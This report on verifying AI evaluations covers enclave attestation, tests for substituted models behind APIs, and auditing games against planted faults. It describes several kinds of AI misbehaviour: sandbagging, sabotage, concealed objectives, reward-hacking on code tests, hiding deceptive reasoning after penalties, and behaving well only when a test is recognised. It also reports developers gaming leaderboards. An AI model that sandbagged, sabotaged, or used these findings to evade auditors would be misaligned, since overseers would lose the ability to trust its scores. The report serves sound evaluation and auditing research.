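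### Running the model and the test in a sealed machine

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a section of a computer that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and holds a secret key, which it uses to sign an *attestation*, a statement of which program the enclave is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to protect both the weights and the questions:

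1. The enclave starts from a published program, creates an encryption key and signs an attestation of both.
2. The developer and evaluator each check the attestation. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
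5. After release, the developer loads the model into another enclave, which refuses to run it unless its hash matches the log. Each customer receives a signed statement along with the reply, linking it to the audited model and the test result.

Both sides have to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken into enclaves, for example by exploiting side channels, which are physical traces such as timing. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let the evaluator choose which result to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak both the weights and the questions.

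The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors rather than a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of that difference came from the lack of a graphics processor, though the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.

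Newer hardware greatly reduces this penalty. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran another model with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with and without the processor's built-in enclave. The enclave reduced output by 15% for a single user but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. Larger models need several processors working together. Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 that enclaves did not yet support this.

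Releasing only one overall result protects the weights but prevents the evaluator from reading the answers. On a test of general knowledge, the prototype's score rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when Schnabl and colleagues excluded answers the scoring program could not interpret. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might blame the model for a fault in the test.

Cryptographic methods can also let two parties compute a result together without trusted hardware, while each keeps its own data encrypted. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that such methods add significant overhead. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that using one of them to train even a small image model could require sending 5 petabytes of data, which would cost $450,000.

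### Testing a service from outside

All these proofs need the developer's cooperation. A customer with only a paid account can still test statistically whether a service is running the model it advertises.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether a service and a trusted copy of the model produce the same distribution of answers. A customer sends the same 25 prompts to both, about ten times each, and collects about 250 answers from each source. The test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from the service resemble those from the trusted copy less than answers from the same source resemble each other, the service may be running something else.

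Some difference will arise by chance. To allow for this, a computer can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and measure the difference each time. The customer rejects the hypothesis if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to 5%.

In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text, 77.4% of the time. A pass is therefore 0.95 / 0.226 = 4.2 times as likely from an honest service as from an altered one, and raises a customer's confidence that the service is honest from 50% to 81%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, using a stricter limit on false alarms, and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than $1. A flag shows that the answers differ, but not whether the cause is cheating, a mistake or compression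 to save money.

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest service could escape detection. When the service used a compressed model for only 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance. With smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20% of the time even when the service used the compressed version for every request, so the 77.4% figure may not apply to other models. A service could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

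The probabilities a model assigns to each token are harder to imitate than its text. But many services do not reveal these probabilities, and the values vary slightly between machines running the same model.

Later tests are better at detecting services that use a substitute model for only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for harmless differences in how companies run a model and looks for answers that remain unusual. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 plain honest services, and detected substitution of 10% of answers with a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share of answers that came from a substitute, and tests its method on 16 models from 10 families.

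*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers and found that one was selling versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 whose answers differed from the official ones. It warns that a pass does not certify a service, because the test covers only the questions asked. A service that can tell an audit from ordinary use could pass every test of this kind.

These tests also need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download an open model, but the developer of a closed model may hold the only copy. An evaluator who tested a closed model before release could keep its answers and compare them with those of the released version. This would show whether something had changed, but it would also flag legitimate updates.

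### From commitment to deployment

Suppose a developer is about to release a programming agent. On Monday the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model. On Tuesday an enclave runs the agent on the evaluator's 500 secret tasks, and the agent never deletes a file without permission. The signed result appears in a public log on Wednesday, and the agent goes on sale on Friday. Everyone follows the protocol, and the hardware is secure.

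The first weakness is that the developer may have tried many versions in private before Monday and committed only to the one that did best. The public log would show repeated attempts on the evaluator's own test, but not tests the developer ran elsewhere.

After an audit, the developer could release a different model. Customers could detect this if every reply came with an attestation, but not from the audit result alone. The audited and released models can also differ for innocent reasons. Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to audit a compressed model and release the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. Customers still have to assume that the two behave alike.

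The developer might also keep the same weights but change the model's instructions or what it can access. A hash of the weights would be the same after either change. An agent that asked permission during the test might stop asking if a new *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, told it to finish jobs without interrupting the user. The same mistake could also be far more serious if the agent had access to a company's live database instead of a practice copy.

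Song's proposal would include the system prompt in the commitment, so customers could tell if the prompt had changed. The proposal does not establish that information from outside tools is true, and other models working alongside the main one need their own commitments. A developer that changes its prompts every week would have to publish a new commitment each time, and the evaluator would have to decide whether the old test result still applied.

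Even if nothing changes, the test may not represent real use. If customers' tasks were exactly like the test tasks, 500 successes in a row would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one unauthorised deletion in about 170 tasks, or about 6,000 in a million. Customers will also set tasks that the evaluator never imagined, and the agent may notice that it is being tested. A sealed enclave could make the agent more likely to notice if it normally has internet access. The evaluator could add code that looks for signs of faked responses in the model's activations, but an attestation would show only that the code ran, not that it worked.

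These methods can show which model was tested and what it computed, but evaluators must still infer from the test whether it will behave well in use. A proof can stop a developer from reporting failures as passes, but a bad system that detects the test can still pass it.

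## Controlled experiments on what auditors can detect

An evaluator who knows which model gave the answers can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Ordinary audits don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows what the auditor missed. Researchers can measure it by planting a fault in a model and testing whether auditors find it without being told what it is.

### Scoring an auditor

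Auditors in these experiments usually score each case by how suspicious it looks. The standard measure of how well these scores separate faulty cases from sound ones is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and an auditor who ranks every faulty case above every sound one gets 1.

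To act on the scores, an auditor has to choose a threshold and flag every case that scores above it. The table shows what different AUROCs would mean for an auditor who wrongly flags 5% of sound cases. It assumes that the scores of faulty and sound cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the last column also assumes that a case is equally likely to be faulty or sound before it is scored.

| AUROC | Faulty cases flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Belief that an unflagged case is sound |
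|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.59 | 9% | 1.9 | 51% |
| 0.67 | 15% | 3.1 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 11 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 19 | 95% |

An AUROC of 0.67 is clearly better than chance, but under these assumptions a clean verdict from such an auditor is almost no evidence that faults are absent. A lower threshold would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms.

### Access, data and computing power

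Arguments about audits mostly concern access, meaning how much of a model the auditor may inspect. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) treat access as one of three resources. The other two are data, meaning the number of questions the auditor can ask or transcripts it can read, and computing power, which they measure by the size of the auditor's detection program.

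That program is a *probe*, a small neural network. Goyal and colleagues trained it on cases with known answers and scored it on new ones. They did this 64 times, with different random choices, for every combination of resources on a grid, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where such combinations exist, an auditor could make up for less access with more data. A better-designed probe might score higher with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve.

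A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. The auditor first sees only the model's output, then also the numerical scores behind it, and then the activations of the hidden layers, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input.

**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, each trained on its own synthetic data, and the probe received 4 to 100 answers from each. More answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

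This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor counts approvals among 50 applicants from each group, and about half of each group is approved, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.10. Halving that error takes four times as many applicants.

**Substituted answers.** An auditor who counts outputs has to trust that they are real. In the second task, which used 1,500 small synthetic classifiers, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a question with the model's response to a different input. The developer chose an input that reversed the prediction but left the model about equally confident.

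When the probe had access only to yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power it used. Access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. With all this access, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69. The fake answers came with genuine activations from the other input, and a developer that could fabricate convincing activations might be harder to catch.

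An auditor who relies on the simple fairness audit is therefore easy to deceive. A zero-knowledge proof of each answer would rule out the substitution without giving the auditor access to the model's internals.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without that instruction. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

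| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. If this held more widely, a developer could give auditors most of what they need for this task by giving them access to a single layer.

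These are averages, and results varied considerably between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, using deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra data could make up for missing access. An access rule based on one model might therefore be wrong for another.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one, a model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it gave a different answer from the one it chose under neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at detecting the changed answers.

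More data usually made these results slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds of lie. This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie, which may not exist when a model misleads people for some other reason. Evaluators should therefore ask what kinds of lie a detector was trained on before relying on its score.

### Finding a hidden objective

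In an *auditing game*, one team plants a fault and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model trained to conceal its objective, which was to earn high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues write that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only question the model through an external interface failed.

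This fits the case for deeper access, but only one team had to work without it, and that team could also have been less skilled or less lucky. There is no way to find out, because people cannot replay a game once they know the answer.

AI agents can replay this game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its activations found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many raised the success rate to 42%. Both the training data search and the tools for reading activations were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

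*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which generated many varied prompts and collected the model's continuations.

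Tools for reading activations did less well, and some made the agent worse. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have. The agent wasted effort on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

These results conflict with the 2025 game less than they seem to. The agent had no access to training data, which had been very useful in that game, and it failed to use some of the evidence it did have. For example, one model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that read the model's activations pointed to the formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The value of access depends on how well the auditor can use it, and a more capable agent might have followed this clue.

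How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the choice of tool. Average success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest, where nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is most like the models that developers will need to audit.

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not penalise an agent that always reports one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports false positives from an AI auditor that examined an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly found nothing in only 8% of cases. It usually reported a nonexistent aim of keeping users engaged. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right about half the time.

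### Detecting deliberate underperformance

When a model may be sandbagging, an evaluator who sees a weak result has to decide whether the model could do better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four auditors five models to classify. Two models underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, although two of them had unusual behaviours, such as switching languages while reasoning.

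The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified one model correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. They judged each honest model more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and concluded that the only model fit for release was one of the two sandbaggers. That model's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model.

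In a second round of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models, and they correctly classified two of the five. The useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see whether its score jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had wanted to release. They ran out of time to try it on every model and task, but doing so would probably have corrected two more verdicts.

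Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an evaluator worried about a dangerous skill may not need to know whether it was, because the evaluator can train the model briefly, measure the skill again and base its judgement on the higher score. This requires permission to train the model and a correct example.

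Taylor and colleagues caution that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. The game also had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to provide a reliable detection rate. But it shows that a competent team can work on five models for weeks and do worse than chance.

### Catching sabotage

Anthropic's auditors did much better in a game with less evasive models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to hide the sabotage. They also included two harmless versions for comparison.

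An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts across roughly 700 scenarios. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or harmless within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The agent would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs without the researcher, who found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The agent nearly always noted the sabotage when it summarised individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report. The harmless models also behaved oddly at times, so the averages hid the difference between them and the saboteurs. A developer that gives an outside evaluator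 only average scores could therefore leave out the decisive evidence unintentionally.

Subtle sabotage is much harder to spot. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher stand in for a capable and hostile AI system. The researcher investigated ten AI safety questions honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged investigations designed to reach wrong conclusions. Twenty-five auditors each examined one to ten investigations, with 90 minutes per investigation. They had the full record of the work, AI assistants and as much computing power as they wanted for their own experiments.

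The auditors' AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance. When they flagged every case they thought at least 54% likely to be sabotage, they caught 51% of the sabotaged work and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. If 1% of investigations were sabotaged, about 98% of flags would be false alarms.

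Auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of their chances to do so. In one investigation, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw, but all five missed two others that were just as serious. For 16 of the study's 33 flaws, every auditor who could have found the flaw missed it.

The best AI auditors did somewhat better than the human auditors, although the AI auditors could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 reached an AUROC of 0.73 and GPT-6 Astra 0.74. With only ten research questions, Shenoy and colleagues could not rule out that this lead was due to chance. Different auditors also noticed different flaws. On a score that gives half credit for a partial diagnosis, one human audit earned 21.9%, and the best diagnoses from two audits earned 33.9%. Several cheap audits may therefore be more useful than one, provided that somebody can tell the right diagnoses from all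 the wrong ones.

The saboteur already knew the honest result and could plan around it, which made the auditors' task harder than if the saboteur had to guess, as a real one might. All the sabotage came from one person, and other saboteurs might be easier or harder to catch.

### How well models recognise tests

None of these games used models trained to behave well whenever they recognised an audit. Evaluation awareness would make the auditor's task harder. Researchers measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested.

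*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) applied the first method to 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest, so later models may well score even higher.

Some of this ability could come from recognising a style of writing. Every model judged transcripts of real use to be more genuine if an Anthropic model had produced them, and which model produced a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the answers. Li and colleagues could only partly correct for this. Asking a model the question may also prompt a suspicion that it would not have had while working on a task.

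An AUROC doesn't show how often a system can be certain that it is in real use, which matters most in the game models of Kovařík and colleagues.

### Reasoning text as a signal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually measure evaluation awareness for their system cards by having another language model read this text, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The results vary widely:

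- Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, as Li and colleagues report.
- They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
- For the later Claude Opus 4.7, the system card gives about 9% in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026).
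- In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition.

These figures come from different tests and different judges, so they do not form a trend. The 9% for Opus 4.7 could mean that the model recognised fewer tests than Sonnet 4.5, mentioned them less often, or was given more convincing tests. Since newer models are better at recognising tests when asked, a low rate of mentioning them is poor evidence that a model is unaware.

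Suppose a model mentions being tested 10% of the time when it has recognised a test, and 1% of the time, by mistake, when it hasn't. Such a remark then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the model being aware. The absence of a remark has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, in favour of the model being unaware, which is almost no evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports extremely few such remarks in its tests, but still describes it as likely that models were sometimes aware without mentioning it.

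The evidence is mixed on whether a model's remarks about being tested affect what it does next. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on open models, in which a similar change had at most a small effect on their answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its activations, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. At least some of that model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

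*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. The evaluator could do this only because the model's suspicions were visible, and a model that had the same suspicions but did not mention them might have received a favourable assessment.

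Reasoning text can also reveal a hidden goal when a model behaves well. In one of the transcripts from Treutlein and colleagues, a saboteur correctly refused an employee's unauthorised request to release another AI model. But in its reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

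Signs of deception in a model's reasoning are fragile evidence because a developer can train them away. Kovařík and colleagues recount that when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour. Clean reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the developer rewarded it during training. An evaluator would need to see the training records to know whether this happened.

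### Faults nobody planted

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know it is there, so they can count how often auditors miss it. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may be weak. Planted faults can help distinguish these explanations, but only if they resemble faults a real model might have.

Planted faults are in some ways easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a fault that developed gradually might be more diffuse. Auditors in a game also know what sort of problem to look for and roughly how likely it is. In an ordinary audit, they would have to consider many kinds of fault, most of them absent.

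In other ways, planted faults are harder to detect than accidental ones. The team that made the sandbagging models chose both the models and the tests to defeat the auditors. An accidental fault would not have been chosen to evade detection, and a model that had to reason its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its reasoning text. The game is therefore probably a better guide to how auditors would do against a malicious developer than against a careless one.

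For these reasons, a detection rate from a game is not even a rough estimate of the rate in ordinary audits. A failure can still be informative if the conditions favoured the auditor. If an auditor with full access and plenty of time misses a conspicuous planted fault, an evaluator has good reason to distrust a clean verdict from the same method.

Success in Anthropic's game makes a clean audit evidence that a Claude model is not openly sabotaging the company. The strength of that evidence is uncertain, because a method that caught only 37% of openly sabotaging models would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. With that detection rate and no false alarms, a clean audit would raise an evaluator's confidence that a model is not openly sabotaging the company from 50% to just 61%. It would be even weaker evidence against subtle sabotage, or against sabotage by a model that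 waited until it was sure it was not in a test.

Researchers can also search ordinary models for unplanted faults. A clear example proves that a fault can occur without being planted, at least in the scenario that produced it, but it doesn't show how common the fault is. Anthropic warns that the frequencies from one such search are rough, because the search targeted interesting failures and many scenarios were adapted to the particular models used. A model that fails less often than another in those scenarios may be safer, or the search may have missed the version of the scenario that would have made it fail.

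## Observed gaps between published scores and behaviour

Experiments with planted faults show what auditors can miss, but they don't measure how often developers' published scores are misleading. Evidence on that question comes from real leaderboards, benchmarks and system cards. This evidence is observational. Researchers did not set the testing conditions, such as how many versions each developer tested, so it rarely shows what a score would have been under other conditions.

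A score can misstate how a system behaves because the test has errors or because the developer gamed it, by doing something that raised the score more than it improved the product. Outsiders often know only that the developer had an opportunity to game the test, for example because it had seen the questions. That is a reason to trust the score less, but it does not show that the developer gamed the test.

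### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A user asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with a statistical model that accounts for the strength of each opponent.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025. Shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, it was testing 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, and Google was testing ten. Including variants on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta's total was 43. Developers did not have to publish the scores of private variants.

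Reporting only the best of many variants overstates quality, but the size of the effect on LMArena is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two figures from simulations, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

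The spread of the variants' measured scores explains most of the disagreement. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean with ten variants, 1.87 with 20, and 2.25 with 50. Each estimate therefore implies a particular spread.

| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain from reporting the best | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
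| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 points | 27 points |
| LMArena | 50 | about 11 points | 5 points |

After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, random error alone would give a standard deviation of about 6 points. LMArena's figure therefore seems to reflect only this error, but real variants also differ in how much voters like them.

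Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked, on the live LMArena leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena points out that the margins of error overlap for both pairs, though only slightly for the two different versions. Two pairs are too few to establish a typical gain from multiple entries, but they show that the leaderboard is so crowded that a few points of luck can move a model several places.

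LMArena is right that new votes remove luck, but no rerun can correct for a variant that happens to suit the test. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes a possible case from April 2025. Meta's Maverick model reached second place, which confused users who had tried it and thought it worse than some lower-ranked models. The version on the leaderboard differed slightly from theirs and had been optimised for conversation.

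The published score comes closest to gaming of anything in the dispute, because it was for a model that customers could not use. Meta's 27 private variants are weaker evidence of gaming. Developers often finish training with several candidates and need some way to choose between them, and nobody outside Meta has published the scores of the unreleased variants.

Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which they could have used for training. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment shows what a developer could gain from the data, but it doesn't show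 that Google or OpenAI trained on it.

Both sides have something at stake, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena was defending its own product. The study began after Cohere staff noticed that one of their models appeared in unusually few contests. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew they could test such variants. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

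The operator, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under its policy as updated on 30 April 2026, a model tested before release gets only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models. But developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant partway through. Readers of the leaderboard cannot tell how many variants a developer tested to get a score. Singh and colleagues had asked for every private score to be published and for a limit of, say, three variants at a time.

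### Faults in the tests themselves

Developers have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, as a standard measure of coding ability since 2024. Each problem comes from a bug reported in a public software project. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Most of the flawed tests rejected correct fixes. One required a function called `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentioned that name.

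The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. But faulty tests could account for most of the leading model's failures, since a model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the highest score at the time was 80.9%.

Other flaws in the benchmark raise scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording, which shows that they had seen this material in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on the project's later release notes.

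The problems and their solutions are on public websites, so a developer that trains on public code will pick them up unless it takes care to filter them out. An outsider can't tell whether the developer included them through carelessness or on purpose, but the score is unreliable either way.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these reject correct work, and others test so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

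The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have guessed what the tests required, benefited from weak tests or found the answers somewhere, but we can't tell which from the score.

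*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an online post by an outsider who audited the whole benchmark, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher, but the two are compatible because OpenAI also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

### A developer that audits its own yardstick

OpenAI is scored on both of these benchmarks and helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it has an interest in what its audits find. A developer that examines only the problems its own model fails will find errors that lower its score and overlook errors that raise it. The review of 138 problems had this bias, although the search for memorised answers looked for a flaw that raises scores. A developer could also declare a benchmark worthless just as a competitor takes the lead, though neither audit contains evidence that OpenAI did this.

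Some of the findings went against OpenAI's interests. It reported that its own model had memorised answers, and it had to retract its advice. It also published individual examples, which anyone can compare with the public code. These are more trustworthy than the percentages, which depend on judgement. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, the engineers and the AI agents differed by nearly seven percentage points.

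OpenAI was also well placed to do the work because it had records of many attempts by its own models and could afford several engineers per task. An evaluator can reasonably accept that these benchmarks are flawed, but not that a benchmark is sound just because a developer has not criticised it. A more balanced audit would randomly sample both passes and failures from several developers' models.

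### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A score can also change greatly without any error in the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

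The scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

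| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also came from runs with different amounts of reasoning, but this hardly matters, because the gap is at least about 36 points at every setting. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort and OpenAI's memory features than with maximum effort and the Standard harness.

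ARC Prize treats the Standard score as a like-for-like comparison because every model plays through the same minimal interface, so one model cannot beat another because its developer supplied better memory software. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the support its developer built for it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that the higher score better matches what customers experience, because its own products use the same memory features.

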